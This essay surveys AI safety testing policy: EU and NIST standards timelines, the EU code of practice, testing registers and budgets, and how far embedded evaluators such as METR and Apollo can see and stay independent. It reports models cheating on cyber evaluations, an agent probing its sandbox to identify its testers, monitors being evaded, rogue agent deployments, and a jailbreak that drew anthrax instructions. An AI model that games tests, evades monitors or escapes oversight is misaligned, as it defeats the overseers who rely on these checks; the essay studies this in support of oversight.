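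As a result, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model tries to disable its monitor during a test, the tester has found a real problem whether or not the model suspected it was being tested, but the tester learns much less if the model doesn't try.

### What a standard can require now

Standards organisations could write reporting rules now. Anyone publishing a safety result would have to state which ability or behaviour the test was meant to measure, which version of the model testers used and with which safeguards, how hard they tried to elicit the ability, how many trials they ran, and how uncertain the result is. These rules don't require agreement about what is safe. They would have shown any reader that the Beam conclusion was weak, and they would stop companies from using a few questions to claim that one model is safer than another.

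Much of the test procedure is ready too. Researchers know how to register a study in advance, assign people to groups at random, and keep graders from knowing who had the model. Repeated runs and secret questions are also well understood. NIST has a channel for turning such practices into standards. In 2025 it outlined a "zero draft" on AI testing, a preliminary text meant to fit with ISO/IEC standards.

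It is less clear how far testers should use the same tests. NIST's August 2026 draft AI 200-2 gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That is sensible for a hospital and a bank, which use AI differently. But it would give frontier developers too much room to choose easy tests, so a standard should require at least a few common tests for the gravest hazards.

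Limits on uplift are harder to set. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) still urges regulators to set explicit thresholds, for example by making review mandatory when an uplift ratio exceeds a fixed value. The argument is strong because companies already act on weaker evidence than a standards committee would want. Small trials with Claude Opus 4, for example, contributed to Anthropic's decision to put it under stricter safeguards. A threshold that triggers a review can also be rough, since the review can correct a false alarm with some loss of time and money. Regulators could reasonably adopt such a threshold now, as long as a study too small to detect the effect doesn't count as a pass. A threshold that automatically clears or bans a model would need studies several times the size of the largest so far.

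No one can yet set a pass mark for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users intend. Those who want one now can argue that a crude mark would stop the worst models, that committees can revise it, and that without one each company will keep deciding for itself. These are good reasons to fail a model that deceives or sabotages in a test, and a standard could already require developers to report and investigate every such case before release.

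Certifying models that pass is harder to justify. Developers under pressure to pass would retrain a model until the bad behaviour disappeared from the test, and they could not tell whether they had removed the behaviour or taught the model to recognise the test. Certification would then favour the models best at hiding bad behaviour. A pass mark would become defensible if testers could show, across several generations of models, that test results before release predicted what monitors found afterwards.

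## Can standards be agreed fast enough?

Testers could agree on reporting rules today, but a committee would still have to turn them into a standard. ISO lets a committee plan for 18, 24 or 36 months between approving a project and publishing the standard. The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of those standards in July 2026, and by that summer OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6.

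Even the last few weeks of the process are long compared with how often AI companies release new models. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the quality management standard EN 18286, shows that the final vote closed on 11 June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 five days later and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, both before CEN and CENELEC had published the text their members had approved.

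Speed matters more for some rules than others. A duty to keep records of tests makes as much sense for GPT-5.6 as it did for GPT-4. But if a committee had named a particular biology benchmark in 2023, the leading models would probably all score near the top of it by now.

### How the European standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reported in April 2025 that the two organisations already expected to finish in 2026. In a 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU, their AI committee, JTC 21, put the start of the high-risk rules in August 2026 and the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Companies might therefore have had to comply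 with the rules before the standards meant to explain them were available.

The work was slow partly because the Commission requested the standards 14 months before the final AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the experts began writing detailed standards for a law that was still changing. The size of the committee also slowed the work. Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, calls it the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen. Smith wrote in an earlier post that the Commission also wanted standards on subjects that had no established practice to write down.

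Smith also shows that standards are often late in Europe. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan on paying an outside body to assess their products. Revising a cement standard has taken more than a decade, but the industry found other ways to comply. Cement changed little in that time, whereas a late AI standard may describe systems that are no longer sold.

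### The shortcut of October 2025

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of delayed standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 and describes two exceptional measures.

The first concerned six of the most delayed drafts. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish them, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Normally the working group argues over the text until its members can accept it. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a client note from the law firm CMS, lists trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts. These subjects include some of the most contested questions in the AI Act.

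The second measure let CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without the usual Formal Vote if the national members approved it at the public enquiry. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a country could vote yes, point out a mistake, and still see the standard published with that mistake.

About a week later, the leaders of several drafting projects asked CEN and CENELEC to return to the consensus process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they objected to handing the drafts to handpicked experts, which they thought broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that anyone could still comment at the enquiry. According to ETUC, the committee's chair then took the experts' concerns into account when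 writing a plan to carry out the decision.

The protesters were right about the drafting group. A working group that receives a text for final comments can object to a clause, but the drafters no longer have to negotiate until the objection is settled. People who join at the enquiry stage face a finished text, and the small organisations that had struggled to attend the earlier meetings lose the most. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* warns of a further risk, that European standards written without an open, consensus-based process could conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines on trade barriers.

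The draft quality management standard failed at the enquiry, even though its working group had agreed on it unanimously. ETUC reported in February 2026 that too few national members had voted in favour, and that those who did represented too little of Europe's population. The members sent 1,288 comments. Because the vote failed, the experts had to work through the comments, including at a five-day meeting in London in March, and the members voted again in June. After a positive vote, CEN and CENELEC could have used the shortcut to publish the standard and leave all the comments for the second edition.

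The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group had agreed on its draft. According to the European Parliament, it was still the only one cited a week later, and the rest were in development. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists 18 published standards from JTC 21, but they include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. Several of the requested standards may not arrive until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The emergency measures have therefore reduced trust somewhat without delivering the full set of standards by the end of 2026.

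### Postponing the law instead

The Commission also had the power to write binding "common specifications" to replace the missing standards. CADE, drawing on documents seen by the news site Euractiv, describes a plan to issue non-binding guidelines if the standards were still unavailable. Officials can write guidelines quickly because nobody has to vote on them, but a company that follows them does not get the presumption of conformity.

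Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act until the standards were ready. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments that would link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The rules would start in December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Tying the start date to the standards would have spared companies from complying without guidance, but it would also have given any company that disliked the rules a reason to prolong the drafting.

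Parliament and the member states kept the late dates but dropped the link to the standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation lists the delayed standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the reasons for the change.

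The regulation that fixed the new dates took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. A company that had spent money to be ready on time gained little over one that had gambled on a delay.

The postponement will also have effects after 2027. A company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor of software for ranking job applicants thus has 16 more months to put a product on the market and keep it exempt. Raposo (2026), by contrast, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she criticises the Omnibus for only giving Brussels more time.

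### A code written in nine months

For general-purpose models, the EU used a faster method. The AI Act called for a code of practice that developers could follow until a harmonised standard existed. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, to chair the work and write the text. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The work took just over nine months, compared with 41 months from request to citation for the first harmonised standard.

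The chairs were faster mainly because nobody had a veto. Participants could comment on a draft, and the model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, but the draft didn't have to pass a national vote. More people could take part directly than in a national standards committee, which requires a seat, but they had less power over the result.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Besides running its own tests, a developer must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early,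 for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model to study its risks.

This is more than any European standard yet requires of a frontier model. But the chairs saved time by leaving the hardest choice to the developers. Each company defines its own levels of risk and says which it will accept. Under the pathogen requirement, a signatory has to look for uplift and let outsiders look too, but the code does not say how much uplift is too much.

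The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

Signing brings limited legal protection, since the code carries no presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through a formal implementing act. To show how they comply, developers can still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate. The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for a harmonised standard to replace the code.

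The code was still worth having. A harmonised standard on the same subjects, started at the same time and written at the pace of EN 18286, would appear in early 2028. Until then, the AI Office would have had to enforce the Act's general wording, which each developer could interpret in its own way. The code's thresholds are its weak point, but a slower process might not have produced better ones, because most of the uplift studies needed to set them had not yet been done.

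### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the normal process without replacing it. In March 2025 it started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", texts written before a standards organisation begins its own first draft. NIST picks a subject people want a standard for, asks for ideas, and publishes an outline for comment. Its staff then write a full draft and revise it. The first subjects included testing and the documentation of datasets and models.

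NIST then offers the text to a standards organisation led by the private sector. If the text is meant for ISO and IEC, the American national body can attach it to a proposal for new work, and the other national members vote on whether to accept it. From then on, the committee can rewrite any clause or drop the project, and NIST's staff can argue for their version with no more say than the other experts. If the members like the text, they can skip the working draft and start from a committee draft or even an enquiry draft.

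A good zero draft could save a committee many months of deciding what a standard on testing should contain, but national members would still need as much time to consult their experts and vote. The pilot also depends on agreement about the substance. This year NIST could write a clear rule on how to report a margin of error, but committee members would argue over a limit on uplift in a zero draft just as they would in any other draft.

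A NIST zero draft does little harm to participation and helps some people, since anyone can comment on it without joining a national committee or paying for a copy. But whoever writes the first text strongly influences what later readers argue about. If a zero draft compared novices using a model with novices using the internet, delegates would probably debate the size of the groups before anyone asked whether it was the right comparison. Foreign members may also distrust a text from the agency whose AI centre has the task of securing American dominance of international standards. Several government institutes could write the draft together, which would take longer but make it easier to accept.

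### Lasting duties and changing tests

None of these methods is fast enough for the tests themselves. Hassabis wants his proposed body to renew its tests about every three months, but ISO's national members get about that long just to vote and comment on one enquiry draft. A committee that put a test in an ordinary standard would still be collecting votes when the next version was due.

The usual engineering answer is to write the lasting duties into the standard and keep the details that change in an annex or public register. ISO 4217, the standard for three-letter currency codes such as EUR and USD, works like this. The standard fixes how the codes are formed, and a maintenance agency adds and removes currencies without a new vote on the whole text.

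For the pathogen requirement, the standard could oblige a developer to measure uplift before release with a test from the register, have someone independent check the result, report the uncertainty, and hold the model back if the result exceeds the limit. The register would list the current tests, what novices without the model may use, the minimum study size, the limit, and the date by which somebody must renew or retire each test.

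Only some parts of the register could change quarterly. Testers can replace a set of automated questions in three months, but running a new laboratory trial of novices every quarter would be impractical. Frequent changes also make it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. To keep results comparable, testers can run the old and new tests side by side for a while, or keep some questions in common and estimate every model's ability on a single scale.

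Whoever controls the register has much of the power over the standard. FIPS 140-2, an American standard for encryption equipment, shows the risk. NIST issued it in 2001 and kept the approved methods in annexes that it could update separately. Through an annex, it accepted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007 two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST left the generator on the approved list and did not advise against using it until 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had planted such a weakness. NIST began removing it in 2014. The main text of the standard did not change during this time.

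The keeper of an AI register could weaken a safety standard with a change that looks technical. Suppose a model passes if novices using it succeed at a test task no more than twice as often as novices using the internet alone. The keeper then tells testers to compare each new model with the previous one instead. If 4% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 6% with the first model, 9% with the second and 13.5% with the third, every model passes, because each raises the success rate by only half. But the rate with the third model is more than three times the rate with the internet alone.

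Developers would keep a register of tests up to date, but they would have a reason to retain easy tests and retire embarrassing ones. A government institute could add a test to hurt a company that had quarrelled with the President, or remove one to help a favourite. A standards committee would be harder to capture but too slow. It would be safer to divide the job. Government institutes or an independent technical board could replace tests quickly, publishing a reason for each change, while a public authority that answers to voters or their representatives controlled the limits and the comparison group. That authority could tighten a limit at once if new evidence showed a serious danger, but should have to consult the public before loosening one.

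European law already contains arrangements of this kind. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change that figure through a delegated act. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission use the same procedure to update the list of AI system types that determines which systems an outside assessor is qualified to check. These updates are much faster than passing a new law, although Parliament and the member states normally have three months to block them.

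A register outside the Commission's control would be harder to fit into the European system. The Commission checks a standard's fixed text before citing it, and companies get the presumption of conformity for that text. If a technical board could later substitute a new test, the Commission would be giving legal force to a test it had not checked. To avoid this, it would have to approve each change, which takes time, or limit the presumption to the lasting duties. Limiting the presumption seems better for frontier models. Developers would know that their procedures complied with the law, but would have to show with current tests that each new model did too.

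## What testing costs and who can do it

Testing every new model with up-to-date methods takes specialists and computing power that few organisations outside the AI companies have. In June 2026 the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to establish the US centre in law with $20 million a year. He called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

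### What a review uses

A serious review before release needs specialists in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning. They need weeks of access to the model, including a version without safeguards, and tests that they keep secret from developers.

Testers also need a secure site, because the model may try to attack other computers or learn about the people testing it. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Tests that draw on secret weapons information also need a classified site.

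To set a human baseline for how hard a test is, testers pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks as the model and record how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used these times to define a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. One of the researchers wrote in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the baselines had cost more than $150,000, not counting bounties and infrastructure.

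Testers can save money by giving a model less computing power, but they may then underestimate what it can do. Computing use depends on the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one model seemed able to handle cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and tasks of about four hours with 50 million.

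Some researchers already skip tests because of the price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing benchmark that would have cost about $20,000 to run.

### A budget for 30 days

Suppose 12 specialists spend a month testing one model. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the top of that range, the team's pay for the month comes to about $195,000. If employer costs and offices add 50%, the total is about $292,500.

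AISI's full set of narrow cyber tests has 96 tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model got five attempts per task. Testing one model this way on all 96 tasks, with and without safeguards, would take 960 runs and cost $9,600 at AISI's average of $10 a run. AISI also has each model attack simulated company networks, with ten runs per network, at about $85 a run for Claude Opus 4.6. Testing two versions of that model on two networks would take 40 runs and cost about $3,400.

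The budget assumes three more sets of tasks, for biology, chemistry and autonomous work. It also assumes that one pass through each set with one version costs $3,272, the cost of testing Claude Fable 5 on *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents. Five passes through all three sets with both versions would cost about $98,000.

Finally, the team adds 20 held-out tasks that each take a skilled person an eight-hour day, and pays three people to attempt each one. This takes 480 hours and costs $48,000.

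The last column of the table shows the cost if each of the cyber tasks and new held-out tasks took a person a 40-hour week. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with human working time. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The column assumes one billion tokens per attempt at the same price per token as the simulated attacks, which comes to $850 per attempt.

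| Item | Current tasks | Week-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 specialists for a month | $292,500 | $292,500 |
| 960 runs of cyber tasks | $9,600 | $816,000 |
| 40 simulated network attacks | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| Other agent tests | $98,000 | $98,000 |
| Human baselines for 20 new tasks | $48,000 | $240,000 |
| **Total** | **$451,500** | **$1,449,900** |

The budget leaves out the secure site, writing the tasks, and an eight-week laboratory trial of novices. Even without these costs, the first total is within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a limited audit.

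Paying people makes up three-quarters of the cost of testing with current tasks. With week-long tasks, computing makes up almost two-thirds of the cost, though that share depends heavily on the model's price. At the prices AISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 960 week-long runs would cost only about $11,400.

Human baselines could cost more than computing if the team had to replace the whole set of cyber tasks. Paying three people for a week's work on each of 96 tasks would cost $1.15 million. But testers can reuse a baseline for later models until the task leaks or becomes too easy, while they have to pay for computing again with every model.

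### Who has the capacity

The US centre had $11.0 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $28.0 million for 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre as "tiny". The British budget and staff figures come from UK AISI, and METR's staff figure counts the technical staff listed on its website. METR's budget figure is less certain because it comes from Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile on a site about nonprofits. The model counts for AISI and METR are minimums, based on the models in AISI's study of computing budgets.

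| Body | Budget | Staff | Computing and model access | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | $11.0 million (fiscal 2026) | "Tiny" (2026) | Early access to models by agreement | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of the same model |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | Early access by agreement, and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion | At least 11 released between April 2025 and April 2026 |
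| EU AI Office | €9.08 million for outside help with AI safety (2025 tender) | More than 125, including lawyers and economists (2025) | Legal power to request access | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| METR | About $8.2 million (2025) | 25 technical staff (2026) | Access and free tokens from developers | At least 20 released between March 2023 and December 2025 |

Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does on its centre. The American budget would pay for 24 reviews a year using current tasks, or seven using week-long tasks, if the centre did nothing else. The centre may also be losing experienced people. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing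 its research, so other testers could not build on its recent work.

Private money can buy computing, but long tasks would use it up quickly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, lists in *Funders* a $600,000 grant it received for computing in July 2026. It would cover the computing for five reviews with current tasks, but not even one with week-long tasks. University groups usually have less money, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising costs make independent benchmarking unaffordable for them.

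Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests models for deception, and the developers' own safety teams don't publish comparable figures. A 2023 pledge by OpenAI gives some idea of the resources a developer can commit. The company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team in 2024. Developers can also start testing long before outsiders get access, and they don't pay retail prices to run their own models.

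### Pay, clearances and time

Institutes find it hardest to compete on salaries. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join the institute. If the 12 specialists in the budget each earned $2 million a year, one month of their pay would come to $2 million, more than everything else in either column. Nonprofits have the same difficulty. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that fundraising limits its hiring, especially given what AI companies now offer.

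Staff cuts and hiring rules make this harder for American agencies. According to NIST, the agency as a whole had lost about 420 employees by May 2025. Obernolte's bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" that the centre may hire, and he withdrew an amendment that would have removed the cap.

Classified work further limits who an institute can hire. An American top-secret clearance often takes more than half a year and normally requires US citizenship, which many leading AI researchers don't have. An institute therefore has to employ cleared specialists before a developer announces that a model is ready for classified review, and pay them between reviews.

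Several developers may also finish models in the same month and need the same few biologists. Testers can run thousands of model attempts in parallel, but they can't speed up a human baseline that takes a person a week. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a team that starts early may test a different version from the one the public gets. AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that faster release cycles are leaving less time for testing while tests are getting longer.

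With so little capacity, testers have to leave out many models. UK AISI said in 2024 that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. That was a reasonable use of a small staff, but a model just behind the leaders can also be dangerous. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. An open model that testers skip may therefore have abilities that worried them in closed models half a year earlier.

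Outsiders also rarely see the model versions that developers adapt for particular customers or use only internally. METR examined some internal models in early 2026 for its first Frontier Risk Report, with access to the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

### Ways to add capacity

A levy on developers could easily raise the money. A rate of 0.1% of annual revenue would collect $500,000 from a company at the Illinois audit law's $500 million threshold. That is slightly more than the review costs with current tasks, and the largest developers would pay far more. Regular income would also let institutes train people and keep cleared staff between reviews. In the short run, though, well-funded testers might mostly bid against one another for the same few experts, and critics would worry that industry money biased the results.

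Sharing tools costs much less. AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of its research software. METR has released Hawk, a platform for running very large numbers of tests, for use by others, including at least one government unit. The US centre gets private benchmarks from METR, Scale AI, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). With such help, a new institute in Nairobi or Ottawa could start testing without first hiring engineers to build a platform.

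Shared tools can also spread mistakes. If ten institutes use the same grading program and it marks a dangerous answer as harmless, all ten will get the same wrong result. Institutes could share the software that runs the tests while each keeps some questions and graders of its own.

Secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another, provide skills that are hard to hire. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or evaded the monitors with modest effort. An outsider with only the public version of the model could not have run that test. Developers could also lend engineers to government institutes, but an engineer who expects to return to a company may hesitate to embarrass it, and could bring back knowledge of the secret tests. Secondments add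 only a few people at a time, so they suit specialised work better than routine testing.

AI systems that run evaluations could add the most testing capacity. The US centre has built an automated system that generates attacks on a model, keeps the ones that work best and improves them over many rounds. The centre also used language models to write thousands of realistic files for a simulated office where it tests agents. AISI's testers used an algorithm to send thousands of questions to a chatbot until it gave them instructions for making anthrax.

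Testers can also use software to decide when to stop. AISI's optstop ends a set of runs once the score estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. A 57% cut would reduce the computing cost in the week-long budget from about $917,000 to $394,000, although AISI warns that the reduction may be smaller when testers plan fewer runs. Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, because one rare success may be what the testers are looking for. optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

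Automation makes test results cheap to produce, but someone still has to check whether they are valid. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An AI grader might miss the cheating, and one built on the same model as the system under test could share its blind spots, so people should check a random sample of the transcripts and every result close to a threshold. Money from a levy would be well spent on these reviewers, because their skills are the hardest to hire and their number limits how many automated results anyone can trust.

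## Can evaluators see enough and stay independent?

Reviewers can check a transcript only if the developer gives them access to it. An outsider who uses the public chatbot is independent of the developer, but can't tell what the model would do without its safeguards, or whether a stronger model is misbehaving inside the company. An evaluator working inside the company can learn a good deal about both. But the company can end that access, so an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to soften criticism.

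### What each level of access can check

The table runs from the shallowest access to the deepest.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can check | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | Whether the safeguards refuse dangerous requests | What the model could do without them |
| An unreleased model with reduced safeguards | Whether the model has a dangerous ability, while the company can still delay the release | Whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test |
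| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model wrote that it suspected a test or planned to deceive | Any plan the model did not write down |
| Earlier versions, training data and logs of internal use | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the model has misbehaved at work | What managers knew and did about it |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company followed its own rules, and whether its public reports match its private ones | Whatever staff conceal or haven't noticed |

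For the pathogen requirement, the second level is usually enough. A tester with an early copy of the model without safeguards can run an uplift study without reading anyone's messages. A company's claim that its AI agents are under control is much harder to check from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also try to corrupt its successor long before any outsider receives a copy.

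Most outside evaluations have had a level of access near the middle of the table. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it had ten business days with the model and its visible reasoning. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. An evaluator in this position may notice that a company's figures look odd compared with the evaluator's own tests, but it would have trouble noticing a bad result that the company had left out.

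### METR at four developers

METR got further in a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

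None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, whereas METR had needed approval for some of its earlier reports. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave partway through without the public finding out, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and left.

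METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. This need was one reason it offered the silent exit and challenged few redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator or a large customer would want them. Each choice is reasonable, but they all favour the companies, so even a reader who trusts METR completely gets a slightly better impression of them than METR had.

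### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

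The company reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so the evaluator's independence matters more than it did when METR mostly ran its own tests on models anyone could use.

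Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. That is a good rule, but Anthropic's use of Accenture as an evaluator is in tension with it. Accenture, a consulting company, announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it has more to lose than an evaluation contract if it embarrasses Anthropic. Anthropic has also engaged METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

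Critics doubt that even METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR itself wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never intended to claim to have audited anything.

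Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. The law requires banks to admit examiners, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The social ties are harder to judge. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know each other. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would leave hardly anybody to do the work, though METR could at least keep staff from evaluating companies where they have close friends or partners.

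### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the limits on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.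 Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

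Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behaviour. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

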